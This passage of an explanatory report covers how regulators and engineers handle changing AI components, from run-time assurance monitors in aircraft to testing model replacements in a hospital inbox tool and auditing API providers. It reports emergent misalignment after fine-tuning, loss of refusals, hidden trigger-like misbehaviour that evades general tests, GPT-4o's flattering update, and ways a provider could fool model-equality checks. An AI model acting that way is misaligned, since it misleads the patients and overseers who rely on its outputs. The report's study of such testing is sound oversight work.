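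A more recent UN working paper describes freezing as normal practice. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not learn on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before the carmaker releases it under Regulation 156. By contrast, the FDA can approve some planned changes to a medical device's model in advance.

Freezing a network also preserves its mistakes until the company has retrained and reassessed it. That delay seems worth accepting in a car, because a fleet that learned continuously could learn bad behavior before anyone had tested for it. The word "significantly" is the weak point in the UNECE recommendation, because the carmaker judges first what is significant and would rather avoid another round of tests.

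Rules for cars that drive without supervision depend even more on the carmaker's own processes. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for these cars. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the driving software. They must show that the software drives at least as well as a competent human, record safety data in the car, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after sale.

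The evidence must include simulations, track tests and drives on real roads, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The manufacturer combines it into a "safety case," a documented argument that the system can handle the entire driving task safely. While the rules were still in draft, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Draft Regulation 185, the version for countries that recognize each other's approvals, is not yet in force. In a treaty notice, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, starting no earlier than July 28.

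This is a sensible way to regulate software that will meet far more situations than any test script could cover. A carmaker would gain little by preparing for a known list of tests. But monitoring can detect a bad update only after cars are driving with it, and it relies on data that the carmaker collects.

China's new standard for automated driving, which takes effect for new types of vehicle in July 2027, includes a requirement that helps even if all the earlier checks have failed. Some systems drive by themselves but may ask a person to take over. If the person doesn't, the car must turn on its hazard lights and try to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. The car can do this without anyone knowing why the driving software had a problem.

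### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation has developed that kind of protection into a general method. Engineers traditionally show that flight software is safe by tracing each requirement through the design to the code and then to a test. They can't do this well for a neural network, because no particular group of weights corresponds to a requirement such as "stay above 500 feet."

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards organization ASTM, offers run-time assurance as an alternative. The first version dealt with unmanned aircraft, while the 2021 title refers to aircraft systems in general. A paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA and Boeing, explains the reasons for the revision.

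The uncertified component, perhaps a neural network, generates commands. A monitor checks whether carrying them out would bring the aircraft too close to danger and, if so, switches control to a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. *GURU* (2026) traces this pattern to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001.

The switching rule is short. Let *S* be the set of safe states, where a state includes things like the aircraft's position and speed. Let *R* be the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft inside *S*. At each step, the monitor predicts the next state, *x′*, that would result from obeying the uncertified component. Then:

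- if *x′* is in *R*, obey the uncertified component;
- if *x′* is not in *R*, use the fallback.

If the aircraft starts in *R*, either its next state is also in *R* or the fallback takes over while it can still keep the aircraft safe. An engineer can repeat this argument at every step to show that the aircraft never leaves *S*, whatever the uncertified component proposes. The proof therefore holds however often the developer retrains that component.

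For example, a drone might be flying at 20 meters per second toward a virtual fence it must not cross, with a fallback that can brake at 4 meters per second squared. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400 / 8 = 50 meters. If the monitor checks every half second, the drone could travel another 10 meters before the next check, and its position reading may be off by 5 meters. The fallback therefore has to take over when the drone appears to be about 65 meters from the fence.

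The proof also holds only if the sensors, the prediction and the fallback work as well as the engineers assumed. A strong tailwind, for example, could lengthen the stopping distance. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) stresses that the monitor is safety-critical, so engineers have to evaluate it as carefully as any other safety-critical component.

The fallback does not have to be as trustworthy as the simple rule suggests. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs in which a neural network proposes escape routes and a monitor checks each one. If the network fails to find a new safe route, the aircraft follows the last route that passed the check. The network can then be wrong fairly often without causing a crash, as long as the monitor is right.

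*GURU* warns against using the neural network's own confidence as the only monitor, because a model's estimate of its uncertainty gets worse when its inputs differ from its training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from an aircraft-equipment maker, applies the ASTM standard to learned components. It acknowledges that such a component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the surrounding design to stop them from affecting safety. That works only if the engineers have identified every danger that matters, because the monitor responds only to the dangers they specified.

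### Saving F-16 pilots

The US Air Force has used a system of this kind in F-16 fighter jets since 2014, although it supervises a human pilot instead of a neural network. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard, and then returns control to the pilot.

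In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity, and his jet went into a steep dive. The jet's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and survived. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

The system's designers ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing crashes, because pilots would turn off a system that kept taking control during legitimate low flying, just as hospitals turn off drug alerts that fire too often. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to take control.

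These rescues are good evidence for run-time assurance, because the system worked without identifying why the pilot had stopped flying properly. They also show how narrow its protection is. Height above the ground is measurable, and climbing is nearly always safer than continuing toward the ground. The system doesn't prevent a pilot from running out of fuel or attacking the wrong target.

### Drug doses and sentences in notes

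A health record system can limit some of a model's actions in the same way. Suppose an AI tool suggests 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen every four hours for a healthy adult. That is 6,000 milligrams a day, above the usual maximum of 4,000. The system can calculate the total and hold the order until a doctor reviews it. This check works the same way whether the suggestion came from last month's model, a new one or a doctor.

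The monitor here is arithmetic, the boundary is 4,000 milligrams, and the fallback is to hold the order. All three can still fail. The patient's record may not show that they also take a cold medicine containing acetaminophen. Holding an urgent drug can do harm, so a doctor has to be able to release it quickly. The check also works only if the hospital leaves it on, and it would pass a safe dose of the wrong drug.

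Suppose the patient tells her doctor that her chest hurts when she climbs stairs, and an AI tool writes in her clinical note, "Patient reports no chest pain." The sentence is grammatical, would be correct for many other patients, and contains no number that is too high. The record's software has nothing to compare the sentence with unless the record contains another account of the conversation.

Leaving the sentence out and letting the doctor write it is an easy fallback, but it is difficult to build a monitor that detects when the fallback is needed.

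| What the model produces | What the record can check by fixed rules | What those rules can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A drug order | Total dose, listed allergies, the patient's age | Whether this is the right drug for the illness |
| A reply to a patient | The recipient, and whether a doctor approved it | Whether the advice is too reassuring |
| A sentence in a clinical note | Whether a lab result matches the chart | Whether the patient said it |

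Developers can add rules about text, but a reply can satisfy them and still mislead. For example, a record could require every reply about dizziness to include the clinic's phone number. A draft that told the patient to call it only if she fainted would satisfy that rule.

A better check would record the visit and have a second model compare the note with the recording. It would probably catch the missing chest pain if the recording was clear. But the second model is also a learned component, so someone has to measure how often it misses errors, and do so again whenever either model changes. Two models with similar training may also make the same mistakes. *GURU* describes a related concern in nuclear plants, where a software fault can affect every identical copy at once, and the established defense is to use different designs.

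The record can sometimes still prevent harm when a person acts on the text later. If a note wrongly says that a patient has no drug allergies, another doctor may read it and order penicillin. The record can stop that order if someone has entered the allergy in the patient's allergy list, but not if the patient only mentioned it aloud.

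## When the model is replaced or fine-tuned

An electronic health record can block an overdose no matter which model suggested it, but the wording of a reply to a patient depends on the model. The maker of the inbox tool replaced its model in March and fine-tuned the new one in June. The maker knew it was making both changes, so a regulator could require it to test them. Whether testing is worth the trouble depends on how much the tool's drafts change when the screens, instructions and patients stay the same.

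### The same instructions with a different model

Researchers have run experiments that resemble the March replacement. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models the same instruction and 45 descriptions of symptoms that people had posted online. Each model classified every case ten times as needing emergency care, a doctor's appointment or no professional care. Two physicians had agreed on the correct answers.

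Accuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4.1 nano to 74% for o1-mini, and newer models were not better overall. The kinds of mistakes also differed between models. o4-mini-high, tested in April 2025, gave 140 wrong answers out of 450, and 44 of those advised less care than the person needed. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, tested in January 2026, gave 217 wrong answers, but only one advised too little care. A company that replaced the older model with the newer one would send many more people to the doctor unnecessarily and miss fewer who needed to go. That might be a good trade, but a hospital with a crowded clinic would want to know beforehand.

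The cases included two emergencies. Every model except GPT-5 recognized both in every attempt. GPT-5 missed one of them in 5 of 20 attempts, but one case is too few to conclude that it is worse at emergencies in general.

A pilot study on treating abnormal cervical cells and cervical cancer, *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, had a similar result. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the reference answer in 70% of cases and ChatGPT-5 in 65%. The newer model did better on precancerous changes but worse on cancers, where it agreed in 43% of cases, compared with 71% for ChatGPT-4o. There were seven cancer cases, so that difference is two patients.

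### How much the host can compensate

Detailed instructions can make the choice of model matter less. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) tested 23 models from a range of companies on 20 invented letters referring patients to a specialist clinic. For each letter, the models chose one of five levels of urgency, from "within a day" to "within 12 months." Four rheumatologists had set the correct answers. With a short prompt, accuracy varied widely between models, and larger models tended to do better.

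Roberts then gave the same models a longer prompt, which explained the local rules on urgency and listed conditions for most of the urgency levels. The variance in accuracy between models fell by a factor of 5.3, from 0.014 to 0.003, which means the standard deviation fell from about 12 percentage points to about 5. Larger models no longer had an advantage.

This helps the case for regulating the host, because the host's maker writes the instructions. But even with the longer prompt, some models rated patients as less urgent than the specialists had, which is the more dangerous mistake. Also, 17 of the 20 letters shared a broad diagnosis with an example in the prompt. Real letters might well produce larger differences.

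Sorting letters into five categories is also simpler than most work in a hospital. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models inside each of five host programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The 107 medical tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and resolving insurance denials in a web browser. They ran every combination three times and treated each score as a sum of five parts:

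score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the host + effect of that particular pairing + variation between runs

Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the host for 12%, the pairing of model and host for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The host mattered most when the answer was deep in a long patient history, because the host controls how much of that history the model sees. In those cases, the host and the pairing together accounted for 40% of the variation.

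In the browser tasks, the effect of replacing the model depended on the program it ran in. Replacing Qwen3.6 with GPT-OSS-120B cut the success rate from 42% to zero in Codex and from 47% to 26% in Claude Code. A record maker therefore can't learn much about a new model from its performance in someone else's product. The percentages depend on which models and programs the researchers chose, and all five models were small enough to run on their own machines.

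*ClinicalAgents* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work together on a clinical case. The system's average score ranged from 0.43 to 0.51 across four different models, a gap of 0.078 between the highest and lowest. The gap was 0.107 when the same models were used alone. The system therefore removed about a quarter of the difference, and most of what remained came from the model.

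### Better on average, worse on some questions

Companies often replace a model because the new one has a higher average score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined how success rates on individual questions change between models. They sent 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the requests. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

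| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following exact instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
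| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following exact instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The upgrade to GPT-5.5 raised all three average scores, but the new model did reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts that tested whether models followed exact instructions. None of the questions came from a hospital. Xu and Wu also chose difficult question sets, on which the models were often right in some attempts and wrong in others, so routine messages would probably change less.

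Instruction-following fell 3.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu's scoring ignored surface formatting. A person reading the answers might not notice the formatting changes, but software that expects an exact format can fail. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some Claude versions returned empty data files, and one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. If a new model behind the inbox tool started each answer with "Here is a friendly draft," that sentence could end up in the patient's message.

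A record maker can't easily predict which answers will get worse, so it has to run the tests. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied five updates within model families and found that no single measure, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, worked across all tasks.

### Testing a replacement

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of important test cases and running it automatically whenever the model, its supplier, the prompts or the underlying documents change significantly. The inbox tool's maker already has 200 sample messages from January. It could generate ten drafts for each with the old model and ten with the new one, and compare them message by message to find losses that an average would hide. Generating the 4,000 short drafts is cheap, and most of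 the cost would be paying clinicians to judge them, though a simple program could check whether a draft omits something specific, such as the advice to call the clinic.

Even a careful test can miss a rare failure. If the new model omits that advice in one message out of 100, the chance that 200 randomly chosen messages include no such failure is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Repeating the test with the same messages doesn't help much if the failure occurs only with different kinds of messages.

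The test also has to include whatever the tool normally shows the model. According to *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a replacement that inherits its predecessor's history starts to reason more like the predecessor. In an online shopping task, one small model scored about 35 points higher when it took over from a larger model than when it handled every session itself. Bad habits might carry over in the same way. If the inbox tool gives the model earlier drafts from a patient's conversation, testing it only on new conversations could give the wrong result.

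UN Regulation 156 already holds carmakers to a similar rule, so requiring such a test would not be radical. A record maker is well placed to comply because it chooses when to replace the model and can keep the old one running until it has the test results.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning often makes a model more useful. For example, the four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model had all trained it on their own patients' data. But fine-tuning can also change behavior unrelated to the new training data.

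Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), tested whether those refusals survive further training on harmless material. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

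| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The models had passed through the data only once, with settings close to the official recommendations for Llama-2. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a summary for policymakers, concludes that fine-tuning mostly removes safety training and exposes behavior that was already in the model. It recommends warning customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and gives the example of a company that adapts a model for a school app without realizing that it has also weakened the safeguards.

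Both models are now old, and a hospital's inbox tool rarely gets requests for malware, so *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) offers more relevant evidence for medicine. It compared medically fine-tuned models with the originals and found no significant overall gain in safety. The UltraMedical models became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe, and the effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. A buyer therefore can't assume that a medical version of a model is safer or less safe than the general one.

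The inbox tool's problem in June had a simpler cause. The model had learned from the doctors' old replies to leave out the advice to call the clinic. This could have happened even with its safety training intact. Someone who knew where the replies came from might have predicted the omission, and the original 200 test messages would probably have revealed it.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect of fine-tuning that they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without disclosing them to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The survey *Emergent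 Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of malicious or hostile answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model, on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56% to 46%. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the misaligned rate only to 21–24%.

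Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned their new task before they became misaligned, so stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to trivial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

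*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with 2 out of 12. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Many safety tests cover only the fine-tuned model, so testers can mistake behavior that was already there for an effect of fine-tuning. The November benchmark compares each model before and after training on eight kinds of bad behavior, and pairs each harmful training dataset with a harmless one. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for a hospital should at least make the before-and-after comparison.

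A hospital that trains a model on its doctors' sincere replies is doing something quite different from these experiments, and its inbox tool is unlikely to turn hostile. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a more relevant finding by Dubiński and colleagues, who trained models that misbehaved only when a prompt resembled the training data. Diluting the bad data or adding harmless training afterwards hid the problem from general tests but did not remove it. A regulator that tested such a model with general questions could pass it. The inbox tool's maker would be more likely to notice the problem, because it would test with patients' messages, which resemble the old replies used for training. This is a good argument for requiring tests of the whole product, even if someone has already approved the model.

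### FDA approval in advance

A company that makes a medical device generally needs a new FDA review before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for a model whose developer retrains it every few months. Congress therefore let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for AI. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the three parts of a plan:

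1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their effects.

Suppose a company sells a sepsis model that the FDA regulates as a device. Its plan might say that the company will retrain the model once a year on new patients, keep the same inputs, and release the retrained model only if its area under the curve is at least 0.82 on patients outside the training data. The company could then release a model that scored 0.85 without a new application, but not one that scored 0.80, or one that predicted heart attacks instead, however accurate it was. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change requires a new application.

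The FDA had approved a plan of this kind long before the guidance. In February 2020 it authorized Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA noted in its 2021 action plan for AI medical software that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan to cover future modifications. The method suits this product well because experts can judge whether a picture is good enough for a diagnosis.

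This approach is better than ONC's, which let record makers choose their own measures. The company and the FDA agree on the test before either knows the result, so the company can't pick a flattering test afterwards. The guidance itself is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but a company that departs from its approved plan may need a new application.

A plan would be much harder to write for a product built on another company's language model. In January, the record maker can't describe how a model due out in June will behave. The plan could list tests that any new model must pass, but the FDA would have to be confident that those tests covered what matters in open-ended text. Some of the most important failures might not occur to anyone until the new model produced them.

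Also, the FDA can approve plans only for devices, and the inbox tool may not be a device. Record makers have had to keep their source attributes current whether or not the tool is a device, but that duty ends on December 28, 2026.

### Europe's rule on changed systems

The EU AI Act has separate rules for changing an AI system, such as a triage tool, and for changing a general-purpose model, such as the language model inside it.

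A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification." This is a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment do not count, so a provider can cover expected changes in advance, much as under the FDA's plan.

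The definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention how much training a change involved. A record maker that replaces the model in a triage tool may do no training, but the replacement could still be a substantial modification because the old accuracy results came from a different model. A few hours of fine-tuning could also be one. If a hospital makes such a change to a high-risk system itself, it becomes the provider and takes on duties that few hospitals would be prepared for.

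These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency is in the stand-alone group, while AI in a medical device is subject to the later date.

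Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Replacing the model might end the exemption. That is sensible in principle, since the product would no longer be the one hospitals had experience with, but a company could be tempted to keep an old model longer than it should to stay exempt.

### A third of the training compute

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models have further duties on testing and incidents. ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU AI Office will still take on its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026, despite the postponement.

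A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could in theory become the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

The rule of thumb for training, six operations per weight for each token of data, shows how high that threshold is. For a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

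- Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- Threshold: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 operations
- Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

The fine-tuning in the example uses 10 million tokens and 1/500,000 of the computing set as the threshold. To reach the threshold, a company would need to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. If a doctor's reply averages 200 tokens, that is 25 billion replies, compared with 50,000 in the example. The inbox tool's maker used several thousand replies.

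A company often doesn't know how much computing went into someone else's model. When it doesn't, the guidelines use a third of a fixed number instead. That number is 10^25 operations if the original is one of the most capable models and 10^23 otherwise. Even a third of 10^23 is about 8,000 times the computing used for the fine-tuning in the example.

The threshold is reasonable for its purpose. Thousands of companies adapt general-purpose models, and making each of them publish a copyright policy and a summary of training data would achieve very little. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behavior has changed, so a model below the threshold may still behave differently. The Llama model that researchers trained on risky financial data also had 70 billion weights, and the harmless data that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals were tiny compared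 with its original training data.

Replacing a model doesn't involve the threshold, because a record maker that switches from one company's model to another's has modified neither. Each developer keeps its own duties, but these don't include checking how the new model drafts replies for this hospital.

### Duties that could still apply

A fine-tuned model that falls below the threshold can still be part of a regulated product. In Europe, the maker of the inbox tool would have to consider several other sets of rules.

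| Rules | When they would matter for the changed tool | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties in the AI Act | The tool is high-risk, and the change is a substantial modification or ends its exemption | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Medical device law | The tool is a device, and the change could affect its safety or performance | Now |
| Labeling of AI-generated text | The tool does more than assist with standard editing | Since August 2026, or December 2, 2026, for older systems |
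| Product liability | A defect in the tool injures a patient | Revised rules cover products sold from December 9, 2026 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms the dates for high-risk systems and for labeling by older systems. The labeling duty concerns whether a computer can recognize text as machine-made, so correctly labeled text can still contain bad advice.

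If the inbox tool were a medical device that needed outside certification, its maker would already need the certifying body's approval for any change that could affect the tool's safety. That requirement would probably cover the June fine-tuning, provided someone recognized that a change of tone could affect safety. A maker could easily treat the hospital's request as a matter of style and never submit the change for review.

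For an inbox tool that is neither a device nor high-risk, liability may be the main legal reason to test the change. The revised EU rules treat software as a product, and a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The risk of a lawsuit may persuade a careful company to rerun its 200 messages. But a court would examine the shorter, more soothing drafts only after one of them had harmed a patient, who would first have to find out that a model had written it.

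## When the model runs on someone else's servers

Since September, the inbox tool has sent each patient's message to an AI company's servers, and that company can change the model without telling anyone. A rule that requires a new test after every change doesn't help if the maker of the records software isn't told about the change.

The record maker can check the answers it gets back for signs of a change. It can also ask for cryptographic proof of what the servers are running, or try to limit changes by contract.

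### Changes under the same name

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made its model worse.

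Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the comparison showed changed behavior, not lost ability. Every number in the test had been prime. When they tried composite numbers too, they found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost every number composite, so neither could really tell the difference. In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the automatic check counted that as a failure. Chen and his colleagues later added composite numbers to their test and found a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

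Narayanan and Kapoor were right about GPT-4's ability, but a product depends on the model's behavior. Software that directly ran the code GPT-4 wrote would have broken in June, no matter how good the code was. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites the 2023 comparison as a direct reason to monitor AI services continuously.

A later change would have mattered more to patients. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began flattering users and agreeing with their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. The company said its standard pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The model's name stayed the same throughout. If the inbox tool had used that model, patients might have received far too much reassurance for several days.

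### How to test which model is answering

Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models from other companies a one-line instruction to call themselves Llama, and the models often did. Without the instruction, the models could usually name their developer but not their size.

A better method is to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that needs only the text a service returns:

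1. Choose some prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for a continuation.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, and ten from the service.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then:

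distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The tester then randomly splits all the answers into two piles and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If only 4 of the 1,000 splits give a distance of 6 or more, chance rarely produces a distance that large, so the service is probably running something different.

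Gao and colleagues tried their test on models they had altered themselves, and it detected a typical change 77% of the time. Most of the changes were watermarks or quantization (storing each weight with less precision to save money). The test usually detected fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It always detected a switch to a different family of models, but detected switches between closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

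### What the audits found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to nine companies that sold access to Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers had a trusted copy. They tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one company), and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. These included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's four. Every endpoint from Microsoft's Azure passed. No test cost more than $1.

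Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

The results don't show that anyone cheated, since a company might have quantized the model or misapplied the customer's settings. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and says that the company did not see the results before publication. The researchers released their code and data, which lets others check the results.

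A different answer isn't necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. If this test raised an alarm, a hospital would have reason to rerun the 200 patient messages to see whether the drafts had become worse.

Unofficial resellers seem to be a bigger problem than the large cloud companies. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit in which 45.83% of identity checks failed on resellers that claimed to offer official models. It also describes Ox Alpha, a free model with no named developer that appeared on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026. A maker of medical record software that connected its product to Ox Alpha would not have known whose rules on keeping patients' data applied.

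### How a provider could evade the tests

Cai and colleagues studied what a dishonest provider could do. Most of their experiments used models they ran themselves, so the results show which tricks would work but not how many companies use them.

| Method of checking | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognize the model's style | It was right about 50% of the time when telling a quantized model from the original, no better than guessing |
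| Give the model a standard exam | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and a quantized version scored 77.8% |
| Turn off randomness and compare answers word for word | Across 100 questions, no service's answers exactly matched those of a local copy |
| Compare many answers statistically | When a quantized model answered 20% of requests, the test did no better than chance |
| Compare the probabilities the model assigns to each token | This was the most sensitive software method, but it needs a copy of the model, and several large services don't reveal the probabilities |

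A provider could also recognize the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests. This is easy if the questions come from a well-known exam, but harder if the record maker uses invented patient messages that look like its ordinary traffic and changes them regularly.

Newer tests are better at catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write at any temperature (the setting that controls randomness). On 26 endpoints running the right model, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. That is impressive for a test that uses only text, but it did worse in the other three setups.

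*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test does not prove that a service is faithfully running the model it names, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

### Watching for changes over time

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a trusted copy of their leading models, but the inbox tool's maker can save a set of answers from September and compare later answers with them. The comparison can show that something has changed since September, but not whether the service was running the right model then.

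Frequent testing raises the cost. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces it by looking for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change in the model can change which token it produces, so these prompts reveal changes that ordinary questions would miss. In laboratory tests, the method cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that relies on text alone.

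Frequent testing also causes false alarms. If a test wrongly reports a change 1% of the time and the record maker runs it every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%. Staff would soon start ignoring the alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints* deals with this by keeping a running score instead of treating each day as a separate test. The standard version of such a score starts at 1 and does not grow on average while the service stays the same, so the chance that it reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

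### Proof from the hardware

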